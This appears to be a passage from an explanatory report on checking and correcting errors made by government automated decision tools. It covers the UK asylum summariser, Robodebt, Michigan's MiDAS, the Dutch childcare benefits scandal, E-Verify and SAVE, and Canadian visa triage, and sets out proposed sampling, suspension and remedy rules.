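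### Why appeals can't replace sampling

Appeals may reveal a bad tool because judges already examine many refusals, but they cover only people who challenge the decision. London Business News' *UK asylum bedlam* reports that 42% of people who challenge an asylum refusal win their appeal, and another 22% receive refugee status after the Home Office withdraws its decision. These figures suggest serious problems with refusals.

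Consider an office that makes 10,000 decisions, including 300 wrongful refusals and 300 wrongful grants. If 60% of the wrongly refused people appeal and judges always decide correctly, 180 appeals succeed. The number of successful appeals can then be a poor guide to what happens next:

| What changes | Wrong decisions | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 180 |
| Wrongful grants double | 900 | 180 |
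| Wrongful refusals rise to 450, but only 40% of those people appeal | 750 | 180 |
| Lawyers become scarce, and only 30% of wrongly refused people appeal | 600 | 90 |

Appeals don't reveal wrongful grants, because successful applicants have no reason to appeal. Some wrongly refused people don't appeal either, because they can't find a lawyer, miss the deadline or give up, and nobody knows how many. If a summariser does worst with people who speak a rare language, and those people also find it hardest to get a lawyer, its worst errors will be the least likely to reach a judge.

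Appeal rulings also come late. More than 90,000 asylum appeals were outstanding in June 2026. At their 2025 pace, judges would need more than six years to rule on them all, although many appeals end without a ruling. By the time a judge considers a refusal from May 2026, the Home Office may have replaced the model.

Even a successful appeal may not reveal whether the tool was at fault. In July, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny. The report does not establish whether ACS or APS was involved. If an office records which tools an official used on each case, it can compare the summary with the transcript after every successful appeal.

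### A rule for suspension

A target does little if nothing happens when an office misses it. None of the Home Office's main asylum units met the 75% quality target at the time of the 2025 inspection. In *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, therandomarchivist points out that the Home Office still raised productivity targets in July 2025.

An office should therefore decide before the rollout what will make it suspend the tool. For the summariser with a normal fault rate of 2%, the rule might be:

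| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| Markers find 14 faults in a month, or the running score reaches 6 | Suspends the tool the next day |
| One group exceeds the limit in two successive samples | Suspends the tool for that group |
| A summary omits or reverses a fact that could change the outcome | Checks 300 more cases of that type within two weeks, and suspends the tool if they exceed the limit |
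| Markers check fewer than 300 random summaries in a month | Suspends the tool until they catch up |
| The model, prompt or relevant policy changes | Uses the tool again only after it passes a new test |

Without the fourth row, a busy office could avoid bad results by not looking for them. The office should also write down what evidence would end a suspension, since a manager with a long queue may be too easily satisfied.

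If an office produces 5,000 summaries a month and each saves 23 minutes, suspending a good tool by mistake for a month adds about 1,900 hours of work, enough for 12 full-time officials. The monthly limit would cause such a false alarm about once in 25 years, so the burden is small as long as the office has kept enough staff to work without the tool.

The Home Office has not announced a failure rate at which it would suspend ACS. If it had adopted the pilot's 9% as its limit, the live results would have exceeded that limit. Even the favourable figure of 30 failures out of 203 has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20%, which is entirely above 9%.

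### Checks from outside

The Home Office responds to the criticism by repeating that officials make the decisions and adding that it regularly monitors the tools. UA.News reported that the updated evaluations the Home Office had promised were still to come in late October 2026. They will be most useful if they include the sampling method, the marks for each criterion, the results by language and an explanation of the missing 19.

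The Home Office should also test whether ACS still saves time. Open Rights Group found that monthly initial asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show that the tools slow officials down, because the number of people waiting for a decision had halved in the year to June, leaving fewer and possibly harder cases. The Home Office could measure the tool's effect by withholding the summary from a small random share of cases and comparing how long those take with the rest.

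The department doesn't plan an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a weak reason, since an audit now could find faults before they affect many more people. In June, the data protection regulator, the ICO, sided with the department over the withheld pilot information. It is now investigating the department's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received.

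The borders inspector may examine the tools next year. According to Bot Mutiny, it has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses its topics, but won't confirm the topics until it publishes its annual priorities. An inspector with access to the files could draw a new random sample and have independent specialists assess it, including for missing facts.

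## Find and correct wrong decisions

A marker who finds that a summary left out an arrest has identified an error in the tool's output, but the decision to refuse the applicant stands until somebody reconsiders it. Markers also check only a small share of cases. In the rest, correcting a wrong decision depends on what the affected people can find out and do for themselves.

### What a person needs to undo an error

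She needs five things:

1. notice that the office used a tool on her case, while there is still time to respond,
2. sight of what the tool produced about her, such as the summary, score or matched record,
3. reasons that answer her own evidence,
4. a reviewer with the power to change the result, and
5. no loss while the matter is open.

A weakness in any of these steps reduces the number of errors corrected. Suppose 80% of wrongly refused people receive the letter, 60% of those understand what went wrong, half of those challenge the decision in time, and the reviewer corrects 90% of the challenged decisions. The office then corrects about 22% of its wrongful refusals (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9). A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 24%, whereas a letter that 90% of recipients understood would raise it to 32%.

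Two of the tools described earlier leave large gaps:

| What she needs | Asylum applicant whose interview ACS summarised | Visitor visa applicant whom Canada's triage sent to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | General information online, nothing about her own file |
| Sight of the output | None | None |
| Reasons | A letter, which won't show whether the official relied on the summary | A letter, often in standard phrases according to lawyers |
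| Reviewer | Usually a tribunal that can decide the claim again | Usually a court that can only send the case back |
| No loss meanwhile | She can usually stay during an appeal | She can't travel |

The asylum applicant can still win her appeal by telling the judge about the arrest, but neither she nor the judge will learn that the summary omitted it, so the fault stays in place and can affect the next applicant. The visa applicant can't contest her label because she never sees it. One Canadian lawyer told Jagannathan that she had found risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

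Outsiders also struggle to get information about these tools. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, spent 2020 to 2022 asking for information about the Home Office's sham-marriage tool, according to Legal Action Group. One reply took nearly eight months. In early 2023 the charity learned that the tool now used six criteria instead of eight, but not when or why the Home Office had changed them.

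Preventing fraud is a fair reason to withhold the criteria of a risk score, but not to withhold a summary, which is meant to contain only what the applicant said. The office could let her check the summary with almost no extra work.

### Robodebt: a debt unless you disprove it

In Australia, the amount of a working-age benefit depends on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used annual income figures instead, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on it in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes a process that went roughly like this:

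1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, a letter told the recipient to explain online, sometimes for earnings five years old. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months.
3. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
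4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the software recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department deducted the debt from her current benefits, or sent debt collectors and took her tax refund.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, goes on benefits for the other half and correctly declares no income. If her employer reports that she worked the whole year, the software averages her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, and she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

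Officers had previously used such differences only as a reason to investigate, and followed up about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to investigate the differences themselves. The department's own pilots had shown that only about 40% of people contacted it. By 27 January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

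The department's partner ministry had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Newspapers published many stories about false debts in December 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. He reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him. It also found that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and it cleared four other people. Neither Wilson nor Withnell will be prosecuted on its findings, because key admissions can't be used in a criminal court.

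An agency can correct every error that reaches a reviewer and still protect the rule that produces those errors. Some recipients won before a tribunal, whose members held that average income alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but went on averaging everyone else's income. Other recipients couldn't rely on the tribunal's first-level decisions because it didn't publish them. When a woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

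The government finally sought the Solicitor-General's opinion. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised against averaging, and that November the government stopped relying on averages alone. The University of Sydney (2023) puts the total at 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people.

### MiDAS: fraud unless you reply

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system found that she had intentionally deceived the agency. It made the same finding if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she denied any intent to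 deceive. She had 30 days to appeal, after which the system could demand repayment and take her tax refunds, and the agency could garnish her wages.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and in 2015 faced a demand for $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She had opted for electronic notices and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. But replying would not have been easy. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the questionnaires did not explain why fraud was suspected, and some went to dormant accounts. MiDAS also often lacked information it needed because of a data import fault, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

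A lawsuit forced the state to review the findings. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency first found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% |

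The full review is a better guide to the error rate than the 93% that press reports and court rulings usually quote. That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). In a later batch, only 47.5% were not fraud (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

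These percentages don't measure how often people owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Intent is the only thing that separates fraud from a mistake, but the programmers had given MiDAS no way to determine it, so the system inferred it without evidence.

The middle row of the table also bears on human review. An investigator had taken part in those cases, and the state still reversed 44% of them. Staff could use the same "logic trees" as the software, so many of them may have applied the same bad rule by hand. (The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% isn't a clean measure of what investigators added.)

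Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The rest came to light because other people kept questioning the system. A lawyer at the agency testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice was not followed, according to a later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Three months later, the US Department of Labor formally found that these decisions had broken federal rules. Meanwhile, lawyers for the accused discovered that the state had no evidence for its accusations, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). In July 2017, the state dropped criminal charges against 186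 people (WKAR, 2017).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their entitlement later. From April 2013 to November 2019, a machine-learning model scored new and changed applications for this allowance and for a rent allowance every month. Staff then examined the applications with the highest risk scores. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, wrote that staff always made the decision. But families were not paid until staff had decided, so a false flag immediately left the family without the money.

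Staff handled about 79,000 people in this way between 2014 and 2019. Until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly, and could stop and reclaim the allowance if a document was missing or a parent had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution. A parent who had underpaid by a few hundred euros could face a demand for thousands. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, the parliamentary inquiry criticised the authority for attaching disproportionate consequences to small mistakes.

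Appeals gave parents little protection, because the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. Reviewers had the power to change the result, but they applied the same rule.

The model selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality disproportionately often. Nationality was one of its inputs, though never enough by itself to select someone. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dates this use of nationality from March 2016 to October 2018. It concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the use was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and related violations.

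In the best-known injustice, the tax office stopped the allowances of 230 families overnight in 2014 because of "indications of fraud", and demanded the money back. Officials later admitted that only 27 of the cases (12%) involved fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2019). The injustice didn't depend on the model's monthly selection; fraud teams pursued groups like these in separate investigations. But the ministry conceded in 2022, after telling parliament the opposite, that staff who helped start such investigations had also received the model's scores.

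Outsiders uncovered this case too. At the end of 2016, a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official's spreadsheet listed parents' second nationalities, according to NL Times. The data protection authority received a tip-off in April 2017 and questioned the tax authority, which replied that it had no such data on Dutch applicants and did not select people by nationality. In April 2019, a director admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. In May 2018, the system still held the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

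### Models, rules and policy

People often cite these three cases as failures of AI, but only one of them involved a learned model:

| | Learned model | Fixed rules in software | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | Spread income evenly and calculated a debt | Contrary to benefit law |
| MiDAS | None in the fraud findings | Treated silence and certain answers as deceit | Contrary to federal rules on investigation |
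| Dutch allowances | Chose whom staff would check | Not the main cause | Unlawful use of nationality, and a harsh reading of the law |

The Michigan judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A more accurate learned model could have spared some Dutch parents a check, but it wouldn't have changed what happened to those who had made a small mistake. Testing the accuracy of MiDAS and Robodebt would have been useful only if the testers had asked a lawyer what counted as a correct answer. Robodebt's averaging, for example, mostly worked as the department had specified.

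The cases are still a warning about learned tools, because the damage came largely from the process around the software. In all three, the agency acted on suspicion before anyone had established the facts, and people had to prove their innocence with poor information. A learned fraud score used in the same process would do similar harm to everyone it wrongly flagged.

### A mismatch that people can contest first

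US employers use E-Verify to check that new staff may legally work. The government designed it so that a mismatch has no immediate effect on the worker. The software compares her details with social security and immigration records, and if they don't match, it issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer must tell her privately and, while she contests the result, may not dismiss her, suspend her or cut her pay because of it. She has eight federal working days to contact the agency whose records disagree.

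In the 2009 fiscal year, E-Verify immediately confirmed 97.4% of about 8.2 million new employees, according to the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. Another 0.3%, about 22,500 people, were confirmed after contesting a mismatch. The remaining 2.3%, about 189,000, received a final nonconfirmation, after which an employer may dismiss them. Judging the system's accuracy by the first two figures assumes that everyone who didn't contest a mismatch was correctly rejected. Westat, a research company that evaluated E-Verify for the government, estimated that about 6% of that year's final nonconfirmations went to people who were allowed to work.

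That would be about 11,000 people, so roughly one in three legal workers who received a mismatch never cleared it, even with notice and a protected period. Some had probably found another job, and some employers didn't pass on the notice. Failing to respond still counts against the worker, as it did in Michigan, but the consequence is a lost job rather than a fraud record and a fourfold penalty.

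These errors fell mainly on immigrants, including naturalised citizens. In 2008, legal workers born abroad were about 20 times as likely as those born in the United States to be wrongly flagged as a mismatch. People who had changed their surname, or whose names appeared in a different order in different records, were also at risk. Westat also estimated that E-Verify approved about half of the unauthorised workers it checked, often because they used someone else's identity. These figures are old, and the records have improved since.

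A related federal service, SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), checks immigration status for benefit offices and other agencies. In 2025 the government extended it so that states could upload whole voter rolls and search them for noncitizens by social security number. That October, Texas announced it had checked more than 18 million voters and found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Counties wrote to them, and anyone who didn't prove citizenship within 30 days could lose their registration. In Travis County, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence agency.

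In February 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that federal officials had to correct results sent to at least five states. The mistakes particularly affected citizens born abroad, because social security records may not show that someone has since been naturalised. Nearly all registered voters are citizens, so even a low error rate can produce many false flags. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, a roll of 18 million would produce about 1,800 false flags, a large number compared with 2,724. A state could reduce the harm by checking its own licence records before writing to anyone, and by never treating an unanswered letter as proof that someone is not a citizen.

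### Canada's crowded court

People refused a Canadian visa usually have to go to the Federal Court for an independent review. According to Global News (2026), the court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020, a normal number for the previous decade. It received 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, most of them not about refugees. It received another 6,600 in the first quarter of 2026.

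Some immigration lawyers blame automation in part. They say officers now spend less time on each file and write refusals in stock phrases, where they once engaged with the evidence. One lawyer's client was refused a visitor visa on the grounds that her family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. Her partner is Canadian, but her children, relatives and friends are all in the Philippines. Another lawyer told Jagannathan that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary application.

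The immigration department, IRCC, denies that technology is causing the increase. Its spokeswoman said that AI plays no role in decisions and that trained officers make every refusal after a full review. She attributed the litigation to several causes, including record numbers of decisions and more applicants than the government's immigration targets allow. A retired chief justice of the court also linked the backlog to the growing number of people who want to come to Canada.

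The number of court cases can't settle this. If refusals rose from 200,000 to 800,000 a year and 3% of them went to court, cases would rise from 6,000 to 24,000 without any change in quality. The timing is ambiguous as well. Cases rose by half in 2021, before IRCC extended its visitor visa triage from two countries to all of them, but most of the growth came afterwards. The triage itself never refuses anyone, so it could cause bad refusals only indirectly, for instance if officers expect to find problems in the files it leaves them. (Lawyers also complain about Chinook, a spreadsheet program that displays applicants' details. According to government documents, it neither uses AI nor makes recommendations.)

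IRCC could learn more by comparing visa categories that use each tool with those that don't, looking at how many refusals per thousand reach the court and how many of those the applicant wins. It could also record how long the officer had the file open.

In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that IRCC had refused a permanent residence applicant after a review assisted by generative AI included invented details of her job duties. IRCC told Jagannathan that officers may not use generative AI to decide an application. But its spokeswoman has said that AI tools generate summaries for officers, and an officer who relied on a false summary might think she had followed the rule. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one shows the value of giving specific reasons for a refusal, since an applicant can immediately spot a false account of her own job. If the letter had said only that her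 experience was insufficient, she might never have learned of the error.

Applicants who win in court may still not get a correct decision. An Afghan refugee's lawyer told Global News that the court had sent his client's case back because an officer hadn't looked at all the evidence. The second officer copied the first one's reasons and made the same mistake. The client returned to court and had waited more than a year and a half without getting a hearing date. Tao argues that Canada should write procedural protections into its immigration statute so that officials get more decisions right the first time. This looks more promising than relying on judicial review, since the whole court has 44 judges.

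### Reopening every affected case

Once an agency discovers that a rule or tool has been producing wrong decisions, it shouldn't wait for people to complain. A full remedy has several steps:

1. Stop the tool and suspend any penalties or debt collection that depend on it.
2. List everyone it affected, including people who never appealed.
3. Decide each case again from the original evidence, without the tool's output.
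4. Repay what the agency took, without requiring an application.
5. Compensate people for the consequences, such as a lost home.

Michigan carried out much of the first four steps. It agreed in a court settlement to suspend collection and review the automated findings, and it refunded $20.8 million. The legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The fifth step took longer and reached fewer people. More than a thousand of the accused had declared bankruptcy, according to Gilman, and others had lost homes and cars. In January 2024 a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people, an average of nearly $6,700 each before any legal costs. Carr puts the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000.

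Suing the officials was even harder. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors against the last four claimants because the procedures in their cases had not violated any clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*).

Australia refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It could do this quickly because the fault was a fixed rule, and the agency could find everyone the rule had been applied to. Compensation has taken much longer. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers reopened it, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, but people who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until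 at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging.

Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive anything from the new settlement. Many Robodebt victims got into trouble because a letter didn't reach them or they didn't understand it, and the settlement again required them to answer a notice. Some registration may be unavoidable when losses differ so much between people. But an agency that already knows whom it wronged could send each of them a fixed sum and ask for an application only from those who want more.

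The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that agencies explain in plain language where they use automation, open their rules to independent experts and give people a clear path to review. Under its recommendations, agencies would generally not collect a debt while someone disputes it, and a separate body would have the power to audit automated systems. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

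A faulty summariser's errors would be harder to correct than Robodebt's, because no rule identifies the people it harmed. Someone would have to reread the transcripts. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries and officials had refused 12,000 of those applicants, a 72-minute review of each refusal would take 14,400 hours, about a year's work for nine officials. If 1% of the refusals turned out to be wrong, the review would take 120 hours for each wrong refusal it found, which is little when the person faces return to persecution. The office can do this only if it has kept each summary and recorded who used it, and it has to begin before it removes the people concerned.
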